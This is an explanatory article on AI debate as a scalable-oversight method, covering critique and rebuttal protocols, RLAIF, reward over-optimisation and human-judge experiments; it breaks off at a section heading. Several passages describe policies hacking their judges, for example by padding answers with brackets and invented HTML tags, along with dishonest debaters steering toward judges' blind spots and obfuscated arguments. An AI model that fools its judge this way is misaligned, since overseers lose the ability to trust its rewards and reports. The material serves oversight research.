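# AI debate with critique and rebuttal: judge accuracy and resistance to reward over-optimisation

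## How a debate becomes a training signal, and how success is measured

AI debate is a method for supervising language models. One model proposes an answer to a question, another attacks it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. The judge is usually a weaker model than the debaters, or a person who knows less about the subject. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways for a weaker supervisor to judge the work of a more capable AI system.

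The judge's verdict can also serve as a reward in training, which matters more as developers begin to train models on other models' verdicts. A short program can check a calculation or run the tests on a piece of code, but much of what developers want can't be checked this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, whose code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. People cannot grade such work fast enough when one attempt runs to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of models to supply the reward for training the next. Some developers already work in a similar way. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped the usual scoring models for hard-to-verify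 tasks and had the model in training grade answers against written criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applies graded checklists to medicine and science.

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge approves, and a wrong answer approved by mistake is rewarded as much as a correct one. In debate, a critic is meant to point out errors that the judge would otherwise miss. But the critic can also mislead the judge, and so can a proposer who is allowed to reply. Two separate questions are therefore open: whether rounds of critique and rebuttal make the verdicts more accurate, and whether training on those verdicts makes a model better at solving hard problems without teaching it to fool the judge.

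### Training on another model's verdict

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, is training in which a model acting as judge supplies the reward. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, put a language model in the place of the people. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for summaries trained on human feedback, a difference within the noise. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They also tried a shorter route, direct RLAIF, which drops the reward model and uses the judge's own score as the reward. Direct RLAIF is the baseline against which debate training competes.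 One round of it runs as follows:

1. The policy, which is the model in training, receives a question and writes several answers.
2. The judge reads the question and one answer at a time, and gives a verdict on each.
3. The training program converts each verdict into a number, the reward.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The next round starts from the changed policy.

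The judge usually stays frozen, meaning that its own weights never change. The fourth step is easiest to follow in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm that Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used to train small models on school mathematics. Wang's program drew eight answers to each problem and gave every answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

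Suppose the eight answers in a group have a mean reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An answer with reward 0.75 then has an advantage of +1, so the update makes it more likely, while an answer with reward 0.25 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the group provides no training signal. Learning therefore depends on differences in the judge's scores, and no step in the loop uses the correct answer.

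Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes only the source of the verdict. It replaces the judge with a deterministic check that gives a correct answer a positive reward and any other answer 0 (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). RLVR is the natural choice when an answer key exists. In debate experiments, it is an approximate upper bound because it shows roughly how well the same policy could do with a judge that made no mistakes about the final answer.

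### What a critic and a rebuttal add

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind blog post, names its protocols by the order of turns, with A for Alice, the proposer, and B for Bob, the critic. In protocol A, which is plain RLAIF, the proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it. In AB, the critic reads the question and the solution and writes a critique before the judge rules. In ABA, the proposer also replies to the critique before the judge rules. In every protocol, the judge decides whether the final answer in the proposer's first speech is correct. Each player reasons before speaking, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

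Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each transcript and used the share of votes for the proposer as the proposer's reward, r. The critic got 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In ABA, the rebuttal got the same r as the solution. The two players' rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting a half from each reward makes it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

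This reward rule encourages the critic to look for flaws and the proposer to write solutions without any. But the critic is rewarded whenever an answer is rejected, even a correct one, so it gives up reward by admitting that a correct answer is correct. Honest criticism earns the most reward only if the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones at least some of the time.

A single model usually plays both roles through self-play, which programs such as AlphaZero used to learn Go. The model competes against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both roles but gave each role a different prompt. To train a debate of several turns, they picked one turn at random, generated the earlier turns once, and sampled several versions of the chosen turn. They played each version through to a verdict and updated the model only on the chosen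 turn. In AB, so roughly half of the training goes into writing solutions and half into criticising them. A proposer trained by debate gets less practice per round than one trained by plain RLAIF, and because the roles share weights, learning in one may interfere with learning in the other.

Other researchers set up the exchange differently. In Irving and colleagues' game, each agent first states its own answer, then the two take turns, and the judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a proposer and a critic, as in AB, but let the critic agree with the answer, and both could win or both could lose. Their debaters also spoke simultaneously within each round, so neither could reply to the other's closing speech. This matters when comparing results about rebuttals, because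 adding a round that gives one side the last word is a different change from adding one in which both sides speak at once.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer before the judge. Some earlier experiments told the consultant which answer to defend, including wrong ones, but a consultant forced to argue for an answer it would not have given is a weak baseline for debate. Elasky and colleagues instead used open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it produced itself. They also ran openings-only consultancy, a variant almost identical to protocol A, in which the judge sees only the question and the proposed answer, without a defence.

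| Protocol | Order of speeches | Last speaker | Source of the proposer's reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain RLAIF) | Proposal | Proposer | Judge's votes, r |
| AB | Proposal, critique | Critic | Judge's votes, r; critic gets 1 − r |
| ABA | Proposal, critique, rebuttal | Proposer | Judge's votes, r, for both speeches; critic gets 1 − r |
| Consultancy | Proposal, further argument for it | Proposer | Judge's verdict on a one-sided case |
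| RLVR | Proposal | Proposer | Match with the known answer |

### Better verdicts and better proposers

A debate can help at test time or in training. At test time, when the model's weights are fixed, the judge reads the transcript of a debate about an answer before giving a verdict on it. Success means that the judge is right more often than without the debate. In training, the debate produces rewards, and success means that the proposer gives better answers afterwards.

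Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. They noted that once training is finished, the agents can state their answers without debating. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response at deployment. On this view, it matters little whether the critic was honest, so long as its attacks drove the proposer towards correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Using debate only in training also saves the developer from having to generate the critic's speech for every question at test time.

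Elasky and colleagues collected verdicts at test time, without training anything, but evaluated them as reward labels, asking how accurate a signal they would give a policy trained on them. They also argued that a false approval teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. This probably understates the harm of false rejections. Under a group-relative algorithm like GRPO, an answer with below-average reward becomes less likely, so a judge that rejects correct answers while approving wrong ones to the same question makes the policy less likely to answer correctly.

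Accurate verdicts at test time are not enough to show that training will go well. Elasky and colleagues measured judges on answers from models that had never trained against those judges. During training, the policy shifts each round towards whatever the judge approves. A judge with a small blind spot can therefore look reliable at first and become unreliable later, when most of the answers it evaluates fall inside the blind spot. Conversely, a critic that contributes little at first may learn to contribute more, or may hold the proposer to a standard that a single set of test-time debates cannot reveal.

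### Reward over-optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the measure is the reward, which is meant to track what the developer wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) carried out the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human preferences are expensive to collect in quantity, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place. They trained smaller models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large one, then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

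For reinforcement learning they fitted the true score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, and optimising beyond that point does harm. The formula is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails near d = 0. A related formula covers best-of-N, which draws N outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

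More training data for the reward model raised true scores and reduced over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the initial policy had much the same effect as stopping training early. Early stopping is a sound remedy when the developer can see the true score, but a developer who has only the judge can't tell when to stop, because the judge's reward keeps rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. In their model, with a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy allowed a divergence of K, the gain is at most about the square root of the smaller of K and log M. The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling it means roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their experiments,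 which used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, fit this law closely. The law does not apply directly to a frozen language model that nobody trained as a reward model for the task, because there is no M to increase. But it suggests that slightly better supervision allows only slightly more training before over-optimisation begins, which is one reason to look for help that improves along with the policy, as a critic might.

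When the policy's gains come from the judge's errors, this is usually called judge hacking. Wang's experiments show a pure form of it. In one setting, Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge in four runs with different random seeds. On held-out problems (those kept out of training), the average share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% within 150 steps, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. Against a weaker judge of 1.5 billion parameters, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy dropped to 9%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy did not change. Wang points out that this pattern differs slightly from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because held-out accuracy never rose detectably. The policy seems to have learned right away to exploit errors that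 the judge was already making.

The errors can be obvious. In one of Wang's problems, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Other policies use cruder tricks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained against a small judge that filled its answers with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early.

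Wang's models are tiny by current standards. Even rewards based on the true answers produced no detectable gain in accuracy for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, so the judge does not explain the lack of improvement there. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by about 5 percentage points with true rewards, but not detectably with any of its judges. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy they judged, whereas oversight of advanced systems has to work when the judge is weaker. Kenton and colleagues studied that case and found that plain RLAIF led to judge hacking and that adding a critic reduced it.

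### Four measures and a worked example

The approval rate alone cannot reveal judge hacking, since it rises both when the answers get better and when the judge gets fooled. Experimenters who know the true answers can sort every verdict into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge approves, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that the judge rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong answer that the judge approves, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong answer that the judge rejects. With N answers in total:

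- Proposer accuracy = (TP + FN) / N. It measures how often the proposer's own answer is right and does not depend on the verdicts.
- Judge accuracy = (TP + TN) / N. It measures how often the verdict is right.
- Macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]. The first fraction is the judge's F1 score on correct answers and the second its F1 score on incorrect ones.
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]. This is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between verdicts and truth. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance.

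Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 70 answers in 100 are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time. But its F1 score on incorrect answers is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41, and its MCC counts as 0. Kenton and colleagues use MCC, and their working definition of reward hacking is a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

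The following figures are invented to show how the measures change. In each row, the proposer gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if not, so the average reward equals the approval rate.

| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Approval rate | Judge accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 80% | 80% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
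| Proposer has learned to fool the judge | 69 | 1 | 27 | 3 | 96% | 72% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 20 | 50 | 5 | 25 | 25% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.13 |

At the start, the MCC is (65 × 15 − 15 × 5) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), or 900 / 1,833, which is 0.49. The F1 score is 0.87 on correct answers and 0.60 on incorrect ones, with an average of 0.73. Later in training, the proposer has become more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge approves 27 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 15. The reward has risen by 16 points, so someone watching only the reward would conclude that training was working. The MCC, however, falls to 180 / 898, or 0.20. The F1 score on correct answers drops only from 0.87 to 0.83, but the score on incorrect answers drops from 0.60 to 0.18, which pulls the average down to 0.50. Judge accuracy shows little of this damage, falling only from 80% to 72%.

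The last row shows the opposite failure, which only a debate with a critic can produce. The critic has persuaded the judge to reject most answers, both correct and incorrect. The judge's verdicts agree with the truth even less than before, but checking only for high reward would miss this because the proposer's reward is low. Macro-F1 and MCC detect failures in both directions.

MCC and proposer accuracy should be read together. Suppose the proposer improves until it gets 90 answers in 100 right, while the judge still approves the same fractions of correct and wrong answers as at the start of training. The approval rate rises to about 89%, but MCC falls from 0.49 to about 0.40 only because wrong answers have become rare. A modest fall in MCC is therefore compatible with healthy training, and proposer accuracy is needed to tell whether training is healthy. Proposer accuracy can also rise for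 a while even as the judge gets worse, if the remaining signal still favours correct answers.

### Why mathematics and code serve as test beds

Filling in all four boxes requires the true answers, but developers most need a model judge for tasks that lack them. Researchers therefore choose tasks with an answer key and keep the key out of training. Kenton and colleagues used competition-style mathematics problems with reference answers. During debate training, the policy learned only from the judge's votes and some penalties for format and length, while a separate checker recorded whether its final answers matched the key. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, where test cases decide whether a program is correct, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. They picked these after finding that most other benchmarks were either unreliably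 labelled or too easy for current models, which leaves a critic with few wrong answers to expose.

With an answer key, researchers can run RLVR on the same problems and measure how much debate narrows the gap between plain RLAIF and training on true rewards. They can also find when accuracy peaks, which a developer without a key cannot do. That developer may be better off with a method that holds its peak accuracy through many further rounds of training than with one that peaks slightly higher and then declines.

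The answer key covers only the final answer, so a proposer that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as a success in both RLVR and the accuracy figures. Grading only the final answer also makes the judge's work harder in one respect, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A false step in a solution doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, so a judge that finds one may have to solve the problem itself to find out.

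## From 2018: Why longer debates were expected to help

The case for long debates starts from a claim central to Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, two evenly matched agents trained to win should end up telling the truth, because a liar keeps losing to an opponent that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues did not say they had proved the claim. In their view, experiments must determine whether it is true for a given judge and kind of question.

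The first example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled after Alice's reply would pick Alaska for a bad reason. The debate in the 2018 design therefore continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. Protocols such as AB and ABA stop after a fixed number of speeches, even if the losing side still has a good answer.

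A debate can be short even when there are a huge number of relevant arguments, because each speech takes up one point and drops the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot judge a strong player's move directly but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game. Keeping the debate short depends on an unusual rule that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points.

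### One more quantifier per speech

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. H reads a question q and any speeches, and outputs yes or no.

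Without help, H can settle the problems in the class P. If Alice supplies an argument x, H only has to check it, so H can also settle problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. If Bob may then attack with a critique y, Alice wins only if there is (∃) an x that survives every (∀) y. Each further speech adds another of these quantifiers.

| Speeches | Protocol | Condition for a "yes" | Class |
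|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judge alone | H(q) | P |
| 1 | A | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | AB | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| 3 | ABA | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
| Polynomially many | Long debate | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that, for any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because a standard result already expresses every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula like the one in the last row, and the debaters take turns filling in the variables.

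For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are in a range of about a billion numbers, and how many of them are in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob chooses again, and after 30 halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. Bob has no winning reply if Alice's first answer was right.

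The theorem assumes optimal play, which means both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find a winning move if there is one. It also assumes the judge makes no error on the small question at the end, since one wrong verdict there would reverse the result of the whole debate. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

### A false critique that only a rebuttal exposes

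A smaller, invented case shows why the proposer might need to speak again. Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie between 8,040 and 8,060, before a judge who can multiply but has no time for long searches. Alice correctly answers that there are two, 8,053 and 8,059. Bob objects that she has missed a third, 8,051. He is wrong, but the judge can't easily tell, because someone dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn would try 22 of them before reaching 83, the first that divides it exactly. In AB the debate ends here, and the judge may well reject a correct answer. In ABA Alice can reply that 8,051 is 83 × 97, which the judge can check with one multiplication.

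Alice could have prevented the objection by listing a factor of every non-prime in the range, which is easy for twenty numbers but infeasible for a billion. In ordinary arguments, a proposer also can't foresee every false objection, which is the intuitive reason to allow a rebuttal.

It works here because the rebuttal is much easier to check than the critique. If Alice had wrongly answered "three" and included 8,051, Bob would have given its factors, and another speech from Alice could only have confused the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested testing for this problem by asking for the judge's opinion after each speech. If every new speech still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

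### Debating over pixels

Language models could not yet hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-zero pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge then chose whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher. The debaters needed no training because they chose each move with a search that simulated 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which approximates optimal play fairly well.

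In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. The debaters played one game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest player succeeded only by winning all nine games. In a looser version, the liar could change its claimed digit during the game and won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Lie fixed in advance? | Judge on random pixels | Debate, honest player moves last | Debate, liar moves last | Debate, average |
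|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 48.2% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| 4 | No | 48.2% | 68.4% | 51.0% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 59.4% | 90.4% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | No | 59.4% | 81.5% | 67.4% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to stick to one lie, debate raised accuracy by about 30 points or more. Moving last then helped the honest player by only about 3 points, compared with 14 to 17 points when the liar could change its story.

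The experiment provides less evidence about the value of extra rounds, because more turns also gave the judge more pixels to use as evidence. The comparison was with random pixels, not pixels chosen by a single unopposed player, so the opponent's contribution is unclear. The players also could not fake a pixel, whereas debaters in the later experiments with language models could make false statements.

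### Flaws that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection came from *Debate update* (2020), in which Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with people debating physics problems before human judges. They found rules to counter several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguity, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few flawed steps, and neither side knows where the flaws are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

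A dishonest debater can construct such arguments fairly easily. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argues that it supports the answer. If the debater does this many times, some of the subclaims are probably false, and a debater who is allowed to assume enough false claims can defend almost anything.

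Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments looked much more like honest ones.

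A dishonest critic can allege a hidden flaw in a sound argument, so a judge can't reject every long argument that faces such an allegation. One honest argument in the physics debates had reached about 30 subclaims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater.

The prime-counting debate has the same weakness when Bob's computing power is limited. Suppose Alice's total is too high by one because she made a false claim about a single number, and Bob knows the total is wrong but cannot count the primes in either half. Bob has to guess which half contains the error at each of the 30 halvings, so he reaches the false claim in about one in a billion debates.

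Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. For such debaters, extra rounds add little to the range of questions that a single checkable proof could settle, but they can still save the judge a great deal of reading.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

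In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol that keeps the work manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. One debater, Alice, works through a computation step by step. The other, Bob, can challenge any step, and the judge rules only on the disputed step. Both debaters know the procedure, so an honest Bob can run it independently and find where Alice departs from it.

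*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) restates the guarantee with debaters that run in time polynomial in the input size, while the number of questions put to the judge grows more slowly than linearly. The procedure must also be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probabilities of the human answers shift slightly, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K times as much. The protocol thus covers problems for which someone can specify an efficient procedure. It doesn't help when a model reaches the right answer by an intuition it can't spell out in steps.

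The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for a broader class of problems. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe the game in *When Debate Fails*, Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and Alice picks the one whose estimate seems most wrong. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. If one of two subclaims must be false and neither player can tell which, Bob can give each a probability of 50%, and Alice can't reliably gain an advantage by choosing between them.

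For an honest Alice to win, her claim must break down into subclaims that end in checkable statements. This breakdown must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not change the conclusion. The protection against a dishonest Alice also requires Bob to play a best response to her strategy. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note two further limits in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. First, the guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, so it allows dishonesty on a small fraction of them. Second, Bob always has a winning strategy against a dishonest Alice, but it may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn.

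Li and colleagues designed a protocol without these two limits. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2). Bob can pick at random one of the papers she counts as supportive, and he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

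They measure fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. In a debate d levels deep, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 final claims, but Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 300 times would expose it more than 99% of the time. Honesty is the best strategy for each player on every individual question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query.

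This result is less encouraging for mathematics. If a proof depends on all q of its steps, one error invalidates it, so ρ equals q and the guarantee is no better than checking steps at random. A skilled critic may still find the bad step, but the theorem does not guarantee that the critic will be skilled.

### An attempt to train the prover-estimator game

These theorems describe what ideal players would do. Irving and colleagues had already warned that training might not produce such players. For instance, once both agents had become honest, they might forget how to expose lies, and lying would start to win again. Guan and Hou tested whether reinforcement learning could produce the intended behaviour in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models checked the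 final claims. They trained the estimator on its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), and the prover with GRPO.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's reward was mostly negative, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. The larger models showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

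Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence does not distinguish this from simpler causes, such as small models, noisy rewards and short training runs. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. The debates were also shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol. The results do show that sound incentives do not guarantee learning when the players cannot yet write coherent subclaims.

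### How little the judge must read, and what one error can do

Even when debate does not widen the range of answerable questions, it can reduce how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. Suppose the debate is about the output of a logical circuit with about a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, and three more for its claimed output and two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited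 amount of extra information supplied for each input length.

The circuit debate needs no rebuttal because Alice has written out every step in advance, so the judge can check Bob's objection directly. The same would be true in the earlier example if Alice had listed the factors of every non-prime. A fuller first speech can therefore replace a later reply when the full working is short enough to write down. Harder problems in PSPACE still need many alternating turns, even though the judge reads little of what is said in those turns.

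The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs. Real judges make mistakes, and when the verdict depends on so few bits, a single mistake can decide it. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the danger lies in systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and a dishonest debater can arrange an argument in 100 ways, each resting on a different false claim. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one of those claims falls in a blind spot. A longer debate can offer more such routes, so the extra turns may help a dishonest debater as well as an honest one.

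In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which also tested juries on people, Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial that judges remain reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach. Judges' errors can be exploited in practice. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used rhetorical tricks to shift human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

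Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If three jurors each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But on a question that misleads each juror 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, so voting slightly worsens a shared bias.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* instead changes the debate itself. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob can change some of the judge's answers, and Alice has to win anyway. This stops Alice from relying on a few of the judge's errors, but it also makes an honest proof hard to defend if it depends on every one of its steps.

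## 2022 to 2024: Debates over hidden texts and the first trained debaters

Between 2022 and 2024, most researchers who tested debate used reading comprehension. They took questions from QuALITY, where most passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and let the debaters study a story while the judge saw little or none of it. Because the stories are fiction, the judge was unlikely to know the answers from elsewhere. A typical experiment ran as follows:

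1. The experimenters picked a hard question, one that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that careful readers answered correctly. They kept two of its four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.
2. They assigned one answer to each debater, so one of the two had to defend a wrong answer.
3. The debaters wrote speeches and quoted from the story. In most of the experiments, software confirmed that each quote was genuine.
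4. The judge read the speeches and chose between the two answers. Pure guessing would be right half the time.

In Irving and colleagues' original game, the agents chose their own answers. Assigning the answers guarantees that every debate has one right side and one wrong side, so judge accuracy directly measures whether the format favours the truth. It also gives both players the same job of defending one answer and attacking the other, unlike the proposer and critic in AB and ABA. An extra round usually gives each player another speech.

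### No benefit for human judges in 2022

The first results were negative. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotes. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, whether or not it was correct. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material.

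Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotes, and adding the arguments brought no further improvement. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was too short. The two arguments were independent, so neither writer had pointed out flaws in the other's case.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this idea later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Professional writers added one counter-argument against each side's existing argument, so neither side got the last word. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, gave one verdict after the opening arguments and a second after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. For comparison, they also judged questions using only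 the story and the quotes. Judges could abstain, and halfway through the study the researchers changed the scoring to reward abstention more strongly.

| Scoring | Material | Correct, first verdict | Correct, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reward for abstaining | Story and quotes | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Weak reward for abstaining | Story, quotes and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Strong reward for abstaining | Story and quotes | 63.3% | 66.7% |
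| Strong reward for abstaining | Story, quotes and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% |

The counter-arguments may not explain the 4-point gain in the last row, because judges who read no arguments also improved by more than 3 points between their two verdicts. When the researchers excluded abstentions, neither the arguments nor the second round had a significant effect on accuracy.

Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not helpful for reading comprehension but might still help with highly technical tasks. However, the judges in both studies could consult the story. If they learned more from skimming it than from the debaters, they had little reason to pay attention to the debate.

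### Skilled debaters and a fully hidden story

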